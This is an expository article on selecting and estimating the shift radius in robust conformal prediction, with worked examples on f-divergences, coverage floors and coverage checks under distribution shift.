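# Choosing and estimating the shift radius in robust conformal prediction

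## What the shift radius does in a robust prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A model that reads chest X-rays, for example, might return one diagnosis for a clear image and three for a blurred one. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

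Robust conformal prediction relaxes this condition. The user supplies a number, the shift radius, and the method enlarges the prediction sets so that the guarantee still holds under any change of distribution up to that size. The theory does not determine the radius. Choosing it well requires knowing how it affects a prediction set, which is easiest to see by starting from ordinary conformal prediction.

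### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside a calibration sample of labelled data not used to train the model. The distribution behind this sample is the calibration distribution. For each case in the sample, one computes a nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the label fits the input under the model. In regression the usual score is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|, where μ(x) is the model's prediction. In classification a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label.

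One then sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label. The goal is coverage of at least 1 − α, which is 90% when α = 0.1.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the position of the cut through a counting argument, written for readers without a statistical background. If the n calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the cut goes at rank ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is at or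 below the 901st calibration score with probability at least 901/1,001, just over 90%. If ties have probability zero, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here is about 0.1 percentage points above the 90% target.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration samples and new cases. It doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular kind of input, and it no longer applies when the new cases come from a different distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss of coverage on image benchmarks for which other researchers had collected new test sets by carefully repeating the original procedure. On the new CIFAR-10 images, prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true label 88% of the time. On the new ImageNet images, coverage fell from a nominal 90% to 80%. The researchers who collected these test sets had not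 tried to make them different from the originals, so the drop is hard to dismiss as contrived.

### A ball around the calibration distribution

To protect against a shift one has to say how large it may be. Write P for the calibration distribution and Q for the target distribution, which generates the cases on which the sets will serve. The ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which each kind of case is more common in the target than in the calibration distribution. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over P:

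D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero; it is never negative. Different functions f give different members of the family:

- f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event.
- f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats if the logarithm is natural.
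- f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

The order of the arguments matters for KL and chi-squared, and the target distribution comes first. Both divergences are infinite if the target gives positive probability to cases that have probability zero under the calibration distribution, so no finite radius covers such a shift.

The shift radius ρ defines a ball of all distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where P is the calibration distribution. A robust prediction set must reach 1 − α coverage on every distribution in the ball. The target distribution's actual divergence from P, written ρ*, is a separate quantity that the user does not know.

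Cauchois and colleagues work with the distribution of the scores rather than the distribution of inputs and labels. This loses no protection, because a shift of at most ρ in the distribution of inputs and labels moves the score distribution by at most ρ. The task is then to find the largest (1 − α)-quantile among all score distributions in the ball of radius ρ. That value is the smallest cutoff that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution in the ball.

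### From a radius to a quantile level

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but Cauchois and colleagues proved that the worst quantile over it is an ordinary quantile of the calibration distribution, taken at a higher level than 1 − α. This inflated level depends only on f, ρ and α, not on the model, the data or the shape of the score distribution.

The reason is that only two groups of cases matter. Fix a cut, and let β be the share of the calibration distribution at or below it. These cases are covered and the rest are missed. Under a target distribution the covered share is some other number z. The cheapest way to get from β to z, in units of divergence, is to multiply the weight of all covered cases by z/β and the weight of all missed cases by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The lowest coverage that a radius of ρ allows is therefore

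g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

So g takes the coverage of a cut on the calibration distribution and returns its worst coverage in the ball. To build a set one needs the reverse direction, from the coverage wanted to the level at which to cut:

g⁻¹(τ) = the largest β in [0, 1] with g(β) ≤ τ

The inflated level is g⁻¹(1 − α). It has no closed form for KL, but g is nondecreasing in β, so we can compute the level by bisection.

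Total variation has the simplest formulas. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, give g(β) = max(0, β − ρ) and g⁻¹(τ) = min(τ + ρ, 1), so the inflated level is 1 − α + ρ. A shift of ρ can move at most a share ρ of the cases from covered to missed, and the inflated level offsets this by covering an extra share ρ before the shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, uses the same subtraction to adjust its quantiles. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) keeps the ordinary threshold and derives a coverage of at least 1 − α − ρ under the shift, so it accepts a lower guarantee instead of raising the level.

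With total variation, the level also reaches 1 at a small radius. At α = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 is enough, and the calibration scores can then no longer be used to exclude any label. With KL and chi-squared, the level stays below 1 for every finite radius, because the divergence needed to inflate the missed group to a fixed share of the target grows without limit as the group shrinks.

For chi-squared, with f(t) = (t − 1)², the condition inside g simplifies to (z − β)² ≤ ρβ(1 − β). Zou and Liu accordingly give

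g(β) = max(0, β − √(ρβ(1 − β)))

Setting this equal to τ and solving the quadratic equation gives the inverse:

g⁻¹(τ) = [2τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 4ρτ(1 − τ))] / (2(1 + ρ))

### An example with 1,000 scores

With 1,000 calibration scores, α = 0.1 and a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the ordinary method sets its cutoff at the 901st smallest score and covers about 90% of the calibration distribution. On the worst target distribution in the ball, a cutoff at the 90% level covers only g(0.9) = 0.9 − √(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 83.3%. The inverse formula shows that raising worst-case coverage to 90% requires a level of about 0.949. Multiplying that level by 1,000 and rounding up puts the cutoff at the 950th score.

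About 5.1% of the calibration distribution lies above the new level. The worst target distribution in the ball makes those cases 1.97 times as common, raising them to 10% of the total, and makes all other cases about 5% less common. A radius of 0.05 therefore protects against a near doubling of the hardest twentieth of cases. Putting a radius in these terms is perhaps the easiest way to judge whether it is plausible, since many people who have no intuition about chi-squared divergences have some idea of whether difficult cases could become twice as frequent.

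With the cut at the 950th score, the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues guarantees coverage of g(950/1,001), or about 89.99%. Their finite-sample correction multiplies the inflated level by 1 + 1/n, which moves the cut to the 951st score and restores the 90% guarantee. The table applies this correction throughout, for α = 0.1. Its last column gives the factor by which the share of cases above the inflated level increases under the worst target distribution.

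| Chi-squared radius ρ | Inflated level | Cut among 1,000 scores | Growth of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 901st | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.926 | 928th | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.949 | 951st | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 963rd | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 987th | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 993rd | 11.8 |

The level depends only on the radius, but how much the prediction sets grow also depends on the scores. If a regression model has normally distributed errors, moving from the 0.900 level to 0.949 widens its intervals by about 19%, and a radius of 1 widens them by about 60%. With heavy-tailed errors, the same levels can widen the intervals far more, because the highest calibration scores lie far apart.

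A small calibration sample also limits the usable radii. The corrected cut must not exceed the largest score, so the inflated level can be at most n/(n + 1). At α = 0.1, this allows chi-squared radii up to about 9.8 with 1,000 scores, but only about 0.83 with 100. Above the limit, the method has to return every possible label.

### A factor of two in the units

A radius means nothing until one knows which function f goes with it. At α = 0.1 a radius of 0.05 gives a level of 0.949 under chi-squared, 0.950 under total variation and 0.969 under KL. Most people would expect that much. The less obvious trap is that "chi-squared divergence" has two definitions in the literature. One uses f(t) = (t − 1)², the other ½(t − 1)², and the second always yields half the value of the first. The matching closed forms are:

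- for (t − 1)²: g(β) = max(0, β − √(ρβ(1 − β)))
- for ½(t − 1)²: g(β) = max(0, β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)))

Cauchois and colleagues introduce the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half. A page later, they print the formula for g with 2ρ, which is correct for that definition, but pair it with f(t) = (t − 1)², which lacks the one half. Substituting (t − 1)² into the definition of g gives ρ in place of 2ρ, in agreement with Zou and Liu.

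Mixing the two conventions changes the radius by a factor of two. Someone who measures the shift with (t − 1)², gets 0.05 and puts it into the 2ρ formula is protected against a shift of 0.1. The cut moves from the 950th score to the 962nd, before the finite-sample correction, and the sets are larger than they need to be. The opposite mistake is worse because it makes the sets too small. If a program computes the divergence of the same target with ½(t − 1)², it returns 0.025. Putting that value into the formula without the 2 gives a level of only 0.938, and coverage on a target at the true distance can fall to about 88.4%, below the 90% the user expects.

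The ambiguity also affects radii copied from published experiments. Cauchois and colleagues fix ρ = 0.01 for a series of regression datasets, and a reader who reuses that value needs to check which of the two units it is in. Total variation has a similar problem. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) defines it with ½|t − 1| but states that 1 − α coverage is attainable for α ≥ ρ/2. That condition fits |t − 1|, but for ½|t − 1| it should be α ≥ ρ. It is safest to state f beside every radius and to check the software against one value computed by hand. From here on, chi-squared means f(t) = (t − 1)².

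### Why the calibration scores cannot supply the radius

A larger sample does not reduce the ρ needed to cover a given shift. In distributionally robust optimization, the field from which the idea of the ball comes, the radius can be chosen to shrink as the sample grows. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes a rule for data that fall into m categories. With N observations, the radius is f″(1)/(2N) times a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. (The factor of two matters here too, since f″(1) is 2 for (t − 1)² and 1 for ½(t − 1)².) With f(t) = (t − 1)², ten categories and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.017 for 1,000 observations and about 0.00017 for 100,000.

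A ball of that size very probably contains the distribution that generated the data. Its radius accounts for how far the sample might be from that distribution, but not for future cases coming from a different one. A hospital that calibrates on 100,000 of its own patients can estimate its own score distribution very precisely, but the large sample doesn't bring that distribution any closer to another hospital's.

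*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets a threshold with one term for the finite calibration sample and another, η, for the shift between calibration and test. It measures the shift with a distance that reflects how far the scores move rather than how much their frequencies change. The sample determines the first term, but η is assumed, and the method adds it to the threshold in full however large the sample is.

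The f-divergence guarantee has the same structure. If ρ ≥ ρ*, coverage is at least 1 − α, up to the small correction above. If ρ < ρ*, coverage can fall short by an amount that g also determines. But ρ* is the divergence of the target distribution from the calibration distribution, and the calibration scores carry information only about the latter. The same 1,000 scores are compatible with ρ* = 0 if the distribution stays the same after deployment, and with ρ* = 5 if it changes a lot.

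Cauchois and colleagues propose what they call a heuristic for choosing ρ from the variation within the calibration data, but they still list the right level of robustness as their most glaring open question. Ai and Ren describe choosing ρ as a common challenge in the field. Zou and Liu say they tested their method only on simulated data because they did not know what value of ρ to set for existing real datasets. A defensible radius requires either observations from the target or an assumption about how the target relates to the available data, in addition to the calibration scores.

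## Deciding which divergence to use and what to measure it on

The meaning of a radius depends on the function f and on which distributions the divergence compares. For an image classifier, these could be distributions of images with their labels. For a robot, they could be distributions of trajectories, which are the full sequences of states it passes through. In either case, they could instead be distributions of the nonconformity scores, which are single numbers. The choice matters because the same shift can have a chi-squared divergence above 20,000 between the full data distributions and zero between the score distributions.

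### From full data to scores

Suppose a regression model has learned the true relationship exactly, so that y = μ(x) + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1 and is independent of x. The inputs are ten independent standard normal features, and after deployment the mean of each feature rises by one standard deviation. The KL divergence between the full data distributions is 5, and the chi-squared divergence is e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000. But the score |y − μ(x)| is the size of the noise, whose distribution has not changed, so the ordinary method keeps its 90% coverage without correction. Someone who used 22,000 as the radius would need over two million calibration scores to get a finite interval.

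The data-processing inequality is the general rule behind this example. It states that applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot increase any f-divergence between them. The score is a function of the data, so

D_f(scores under Q ‖ scores under P) ≤ D_f(Q ‖ P)

This is because many cases share a score. At a given score, the ratio of target frequency to calibration frequency is the average of dQ/dP over the calibration cases with that score. Since f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f. If some of these cases become more common and others rarer, the changes partly cancel, and in the regression example they cancel completely.

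Coverage depends only on the scores, so *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) works directly with their distributions, whether the shift affects the inputs or the labels.

Published guarantees don't always keep the two levels apart. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) assume a bound on the divergence between trajectory distributions and use the inequality to carry it over to the scores, but in their experiments they estimate the radius from simulated scores. In one experiment, a robot arm picks up a box whose two starting coordinates are each uniform between 0.40 and 0.60 in the calibration distribution and between 0.41 and 0.61 in the target distribution. The total variation distance between the starting positions alone is therefore about 0.098, but the radius they used for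 one of their methods was 0.051, so their assumption about trajectories looks false at that radius. The coverage guarantee can still hold, because the conformal step only requires the bound on the scores.

The drawback of the smaller number is that it depends on the model, because the model defines the score. If the mean of a single input feature moves from 0 to 1, a correct model keeps 90% coverage. A model whose slope is too low by 0.5 has a residual equal to the noise plus half the input, so the shift moves its average residual from 0 to 0.5, and its ordinary 90% intervals cover only 86.6% of the target. The data-level chi-squared divergence is 1.72 for both models.

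Retraining a model, changing the score function or changing the forecasting horizon can change the score-level radius even when neither population has changed. Zhao and colleagues used a radius of 0.076 instead of 0.051 for the same robot arm after they had thinned out the time steps, retrained the predictor and switched to other scores. Retraining doesn't change a data-level radius, but that radius may be so large that the prediction sets are useless.

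The calibration distribution can also be chosen. *When Environments Shift* trains a generative model to produce synthetic data for an observed condition, such as traffic density, and calibrates on that data. The radius then has to cover only the gap between the generator and the real environment under that condition. One version of the method generates trajectories, and another generates scores directly.

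### The required radius

Even the score-level divergence can overstate how much protection is needed. Constructing a prediction set requires only the right cutoff, but the divergence counts every difference between two score distributions, including differences among easy cases that any reasonable cutoff covers.

For a known target distribution with continuous scores, one can calculate the smallest sufficient radius directly:

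1. Find the target's 1 − α score quantile. This is the cutoff that would give exactly the desired coverage.
2. Find its level β in the calibration distribution, meaning the share of calibration cases at or below that cutoff.
3. If β is at most 1 − α, the ordinary set already suffices and the required radius is zero. Otherwise compute the divergence between two coin flips, one with success probability 1 − α and the other with β:

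ρ_req = β f((1 − α)/β) + (1 − β) f(α/(1 − β))

This is the condition that defines the inflated level, solved for the radius. It reduces to β − (1 − α) for total variation and to (β − (1 − α))²/(β(1 − β)) for chi-squared.

Let α = 0.1 and suppose the target distribution's 90% quantile is the calibration distribution's 93% quantile. The required radius is then 0.03 in total variation, about 0.0138 in chi-squared and about 0.0062 in KL. All three give the same protection on this target because they raise the level to 0.93. With 1,000 calibration scores and the finite-sample correction, the threshold is the 931st smallest score.

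The data-processing inequality also shows that the required radius is at most the score-level divergence, which is at most the data-level divergence. This is because replacing each score with "covered" or "missed" applies one more function to the data and leaves exactly the pair of coin flips.

An example with two sensors shows how far apart the three can be. It is a simple version of a case discussed by Cauchois and colleagues, in which the noise in a regression grows along some direction of the inputs, so a shift in that direction lowers coverage even if the model predicts the mean perfectly. In the calibration distribution, 90% of readings come from a quiet sensor, whose errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and 10% from a noisy one with standard deviation 2. In the target distribution, the noisy sensor supplies 30%. The ordinary 90% interval has a half-width of 1.81 and covers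 about 84% of the target. The following table gives the divergences and the half-width that results from using the chi-squared value as the radius, without the finite-sample correction.

| Measured on | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | Half-width with the chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.444 | 2.99 |
| Scores | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.069 | 2.29 |
| Covered or missed (required radius) | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 2.21 |

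Most of the reduction comes from measuring the shift on the scores instead of the data. An error of 1.5 could have come from either sensor, so the score distribution changes less than the sensors' shares do. With the data-level radius, the interval is 35% wider than it needs to be and covers about 96% of the target. With the data-level total variation distance of 0.2, the interval would be infinite.

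Cauchois and colleagues define a closely related notion, calling a radius a "sufficient divergence" for a cutoff if the robust set built with that radius contains the set built with the cutoff. They prove that when the calibration scores are all distinct, every cutoff they consider has a matching radius that produces the same set. They use this to turn cutoffs found within the calibration data into radii.

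The required radius is useful for learning from past shifts, not for setting the threshold on a current target, because computing it takes the target's score quantile, and anyone who knows that quantile can use it as the threshold directly. After a past shift, for instance from one year to the next, one can compute how large a radius would have been enough and use that as evidence about the next shift. The required radius is also a benchmark for methods that estimate ρ*, since an estimate can fall well below ρ* without losing any coverage on that target.

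### Where the divergences differ

The required radius can make the choice of f irrelevant for one target and one α, but the choice matters once either changes. The three radii in the example above are equivalent at α = 0.1. For 98% coverage, chi-squared with radius 0.0138 gives a level of 0.991, and KL with radius 0.0062 gives 0.992. The total variation radius of 0.03 exceeds the new α of 0.02, so the prediction set contains every label.

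Moving 3% of the probability gives a total variation distance of 0.03 wherever it goes, even to scores far above any seen in calibration. The quantile level for total variation therefore reaches 1 at a radius of α, while the levels for chi-squared and KL stay below 1 at any finite radius.

This makes total variation awkward for problems that combine many predictions. Zhao and colleagues want a bound that holds at all future time steps at once. An earlier method, which assumed no shift, divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among H time steps. Doing the same under shift would require a total variation radius below δ/H. With δ = 0.2 and 13 steps, the limit is about 0.015, well under the radius of 0.076 they used for this task. They instead score the whole trajectory by its largest normalized error over the time steps, which brings the limit back to 0.2.

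Total variation has the advantage of staying finite when the target distribution produces cases that the calibration distribution never does, whereas KL and chi-squared become infinite. Such cases turn up easily in full data. In the robot experiment, a shift of 0.01 in each coordinate puts nearly a tenth of the target's starting positions outside the calibration square. This makes KL and chi-squared infinite, while total variation is about 0.098.

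Measuring the divergence on the scores often removes the problem. Photographs from a new camera may be unlike any in the calibration data yet still receive scores within the calibration range. Even if some scores fall outside that range, the required radius is infinite under KL and chi-squared only if a share α or more of the target cases score at or above the top of the range. In that case, the calibration scores offer no useful cutoff under any divergence.

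Chi-squared or KL divergence, measured on the scores, seems the better default when the target mostly reweights cases that already occur. Total variation fits better when a small share of the target could be anything, provided that share is clearly below α.

### A radius in two parts

Any f-divergence can overstate the effect of a small shift in the scores. Suppose the calibration scores are multiples of 0.01 and every target score is 0.005 higher. The two distributions have no values in common, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and KL and chi-squared are infinite, even though raising the cutoff by 0.005 would fully correct for the shift.

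Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, replace the single radius with two numbers. The local part ε is a distance by which every case may move. The global part, which they write as ρ, is the share of cases that may then move anywhere. Applied to the scores, the worst-case cutoff is

(calibration quantile at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε

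With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is the 92% quantile of the calibration scores plus 0.3. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation ball. The prediction set again becomes trivial once ρ reaches α, but the target may now contain values that the calibration distribution never produces.

An f-divergence depends only on relative frequencies, so multiplying all scores by ten leaves it unchanged. The local part is in the units of the score, so the user would have to make it ten times as large. Deriving the local part from a movement of the data also requires knowing how strongly the score reacts to that movement. If the score changes by at most k times the distance between two cases, a local movement of ε in the data becomes a movement of at most kε in the scores, while ρ stays the same.

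For a neural network, k is hard to determine. Aolaritei and colleagues found that a constant estimated from the data gave a rather loose bound, so they used k = 2 because coverage held with it in their experiments. They therefore set the step from pixels to scores by trial and error in those experiments, though the formula for the cutoff is exact. On wildlife photographs, where they had no known perturbation, they tried a grid of values for both parts.

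The choice between raising the level and adding to the cutoff also depends on how the scores are spaced. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the two as finite-sample corrections and finds that raising the level hardly moves the cutoff where calibration scores are dense and can overshoot where they are sparse. A high inflated level falls in the sparse upper tail, so it can overshoot too.

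### Radii known by construction

In a few settings the mechanism of the shift determines the radius. The simplest is contamination, where a share p of the target cases may be arbitrary and the rest follow the calibration distribution. The total variation distance is then at most p. Aolaritei and colleagues corrupted a random share p of the test labels on two image datasets, so they set the global part to p.

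Gaussian smoothing gives a less obvious example. It is a defence against an adversary who alters the input, for instance by changing the pixels of an image, by a Euclidean distance of at most r. The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of every input before computing its score, in calibration as well as in use. The model then sees a draw from N(x, σ²I) for a clean input x and from N(x̃, σ²I) for an altered input x̃. At a point z, the log of the ratio of the altered to the clean density is

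(‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x̃‖²)/(2σ²)

Averaging the log-likelihood ratio over draws z from the altered distribution gives the KL divergence, ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2σ²), which is at most r²/(2σ²) regardless of the number of pixels. This bound also holds for the whole population, even if the adversary chooses each alteration after seeing the input and its label, as long as the choice does not depend on the noise. By the data-processing inequality, the same bound holds for the scores of any model.

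When r = σ/2, the KL radius is 0.125, the chi-squared radius is at most e^(r²/σ²) − 1 = 0.284, and the total variation radius is at most about 0.197. At α = 0.1, the total variation radius is useless, while the inflated level is 0.988 for KL and 0.978 for chi-squared. The levels differ, even though the radii describe the same attack, because each ball also contains a different set of distributions that the attack could never produce.

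One can do better by using the Gaussian shape directly. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, start from an earlier method that averages a score between 0 and 1 over the noise and then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An alteration of size r can change the result by at most r/σ. They tighten this bound by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores, not just its mean.

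The same inequality applies to the probability that a single noisy copy of the input is covered, so a level of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or about 0.963, is enough in the example, compared with 0.978 for the best of the three divergences. Using a known divergence radius is therefore valid here but gives a higher level than necessary. The defender chooses σ, and doubling it cuts the KL radius to a quarter but makes the inputs noisier. The limit r on what the adversary can do remains an assumption, and the guarantee depends on it.

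## What happens to coverage when the radius is too small

If ρ* exceeds ρ, the target distribution lies outside the ball and the guarantee of 1 − α coverage no longer applies. Coverage does not necessarily fall, and if it does, it cannot go below a limit called the coverage floor. The floor depends on the chosen radius and the true divergence. Given both, the function g used to construct the set is enough to calculate it.

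### The coverage floor

Write g_ρ for the function g at radius ρ, so that the inflated level is g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α). Cauchois and colleagues derive the floor in three steps:

1. Take any cut, and let β be the share of the calibration distribution at or below it. A target at divergence ρ* covers at least g_ρ*(β), because g is defined as the lowest coverage possible at a given divergence.
2. The actual cut varies with the calibration sample, so β varies too. Since g is convex, its average over samples is at least its value at the average β.
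3. By the counting argument behind split conformal prediction, the average β is at least ⌈n g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

Together these give

coverage ≥ g_ρ*( ⌈n g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) )

For large n, the worst-case coverage is close to g_ρ*(g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)). Here g_ρ⁻¹ raises the level to allow for a shift of ρ, and g_ρ* then lowers it by the most that a shift of ρ* can take away. If ρ* = ρ, the two operations cancel and leave 1 − α.

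With α = 0.1 and a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the inflated level is 0.949, and coverage at a true divergence of ρ* can fall as low as 0.949 − 0.220√ρ*. This floor is 0.90 at ρ* = 0.05, about 0.85 at 0.2 and about 0.73 at 1. The set misses 5.1% of cases on the calibration distribution, and the worst target distribution makes those cases 2.9 times as common at ρ* = 0.2 and 5.3 times as common at ρ* = 1.

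The table compares this set with the ordinary one (ρ = 0) and with one built for a radius of 0.2, ignoring the finite-sample correction.

| True chi-squared divergence ρ* | Floor for ρ = 0 | Floor for ρ = 0.05 | Floor for ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.2 | 76.6% | 85.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 79.4% | 85.8% |
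| 1 | 60.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 22.9% | 45.8% | 60.9% |

The loss grows with the square root of ρ*, so the first small excess over the chosen radius lowers the coverage floor the most. For the set built with ρ = 0.05, raising the true divergence from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the floor by about half a percentage point, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the floor by about a tenth of a point. The floor reaches zero at a divergence of about 18.7.

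For total variation, worst-case coverage is 1 − α + ρ − ρ*, as long as ρ is below α and the result is not negative. Each 0.01 by which the radius is too small can lower coverage by one percentage point.

With the two-part radius of Aolaritei and colleagues, the loss of coverage depends on which part is too small. If it is the global part, the loss is the same as for total variation. If it is the local part, the loss depends on how many calibration scores lie near the cutoff. Suppose the scores are absolute values of standard normal errors, α = 0.1, the local part is 0.3 and the global part is 0.02. The cutoff is then about 2.05. If every score can actually rise by 0.5 instead of 0.3, worst-case coverage falls from 90% to 85.9%. It would fall further if more scores lay just below the cutoff.

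### Graceful degradation

Cauchois and colleagues call this behaviour graceful degradation. The term is fair because the floor does not drop suddenly at ρ* = ρ, and even a radius that is too small gives some protection. At a true divergence of 0.2, a set built for 0.05 still covers at least 85.1% of the target, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary set.

The coverage guarantee also requires that the divergence not be too large, which the user cannot check. To claim 85% coverage for the set built with ρ = 0.05, the user has to know that the divergence ρ* is at most about 0.20. A user who could justify that bound and wanted 90% coverage would have built the set with ρ = 0.20. If the user could justify only 0.05 and turns out to be wrong, they can't claim any particular coverage level, because the theorem gives a lower bound for each value of ρ* and they don't know ρ*.

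So the floor is a good reason to use some positive radius even when the right one is unknown. But it doesn't replace evidence about ρ*, because any value read off the curve is as uncertain as the corresponding divergence.

### The experiment on nine regression datasets

Cauchois and colleagues also tried a fixed radius on real data that they had shifted themselves. They used nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 50 random splits of each. They tilted the test inputs, which means reweighting the cases so that inputs further along some direction become more common. The nominal coverage was 95%. They set the radius to ρ = 0.01 throughout because that was roughly the median chi-squared divergence between the original and tilted data, across all datasets and strengths of tilt. A user who has not yet seen the target distribution could not calculate this median.

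On five of the datasets, ordinary sets fell short of 95% and the robust sets brought average coverage back above it. All five had reported divergences above the radius:

| Dataset | Reported divergence | Floor for ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94.3% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93.7% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 93.2% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 92.8% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 63.0% |

The floors are calculated from the formula above, not measured in the experiment. An overall median of 0.01 suggests that the reported divergences belong to the stronger tilts. Cauchois and colleagues say the other four datasets have higher divergences. They say coverage held on ailerons anyway, but they don't say this about banking or the Boston and California housing data.

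The outcome for the first four datasets in the table is not very surprising, because under the theorem coverage could fall by only about two percentage points. The Airfoil result is more interesting because its divergence was 365 times the radius, and coverage could have fallen to 63% without contradicting the theorem.

Coverage could stay above 95% because the required radius, the smallest radius that works for a particular target, can be far below ρ*. At α = 0.05, a radius of 0.01 puts the cut at the 0.968 level. If a set with that cut covers 95% of the target, the target's required radius is at most 0.01, however large its divergence. The tilt must have changed the frequencies of many airfoil cases, but it can't have moved much weight from below the cut to above it.

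A hypothetical target shows how this happens. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 as before, the tenth of cases with the lowest scores becomes four times as common after deployment, and all other cases become a third less common. The chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 1, which is 20 times the radius, yet the set's coverage rises to 96.6%. For the worst target at the same divergence, coverage is 72.9%.

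The success on airfoil therefore applies only to one way of tilting one dataset. It doesn't show that a radius of 0.01 is enough for shifts of size 3.65, or even for another tilt of the same data, which might favour inputs on which the model makes large errors. In one comparison on shifted data, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes its radius of 0.02 as a design choice rather than the certified value. It uses 0.02 because that was the smallest radius to meet the guarantee in an earlier experiment without shift.

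### Why the failure is silent

The threshold depends only on the calibration scores and the chosen radius, so it does not change with ρ*. In regression with absolute errors, every interval therefore keeps the same width. Coverage on held-out calibration data also stays the same, at about 95% for the set in the example, so a developer who reruns the original evaluation will find nothing wrong.

In classification, changes in the inputs after deployment can change the average set size, but the sets don't necessarily get larger when coverage falls. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), ordinary conformal sets for chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90% but contained the true diagnosis only 22% to 25% of the time on patients from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The logistic regression model still returned a single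 label for every patient, and a naive Bayes model did so for 99%, so the sets alone would have suggested unusually high confidence.

An operator needs the true diagnoses to measure coverage, so the fall from 97% to 22% is the immediate signal of shift that the same paper describes only if the operator already has them. The size of the fall also gives a lower bound on the divergence, since changing the covered share from 0.97 to 0.22 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.75²/(0.97 × 0.03), or about 19. Even with 1,000 calibration scores, the largest usable radius at α = 0.1 is about 9.8, which is too small to have given a guarantee here.

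Indicators of shift based on inputs alone are of little use for judging whether ρ was large enough. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19, applied three common indicators to eight prediction tasks. They flagged all eight, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

### Checking coverage with a labelled sample

A user with labels for some deployment cases can check coverage by counting the misses. Suppose the sets should cover 90% and the user has labels for 100 randomly chosen cases. If coverage is exactly 90%, the probability of 16 or more misses is about 4%, and the probability of 15 or more is about 7%. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the claim of 90% coverage if there are 16 or more misses.

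This test reliably detects only large failures. It rejects more than 99% of the time when true coverage is 73%, but only about 43% of the time when it is 85%, which is the floor for ρ = 0.05 and ρ* = 0.2. At 88% coverage, it rejects about one time in seven. Detecting 85% coverage with a probability of 80% requires about 250 cases by the usual normal approximation, and around 270 with the exact binomial test.

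Robust sets also allow an earlier warning, because without any shift the set built for ρ = 0.05 covers about 95% of cases, not 90%. A test can therefore check whether coverage has dropped below 95%, which for 100 cases means rejecting at 10 or more misses. This test detects a coverage of 85% about 94% of the time and gives a false alarm about 3% of the time when there is no shift. But it also rejects about 55% of the time when coverage is exactly 90%, which still meets the guarantee, so it is better suited to prompting a closer look than to taking a system out of service.

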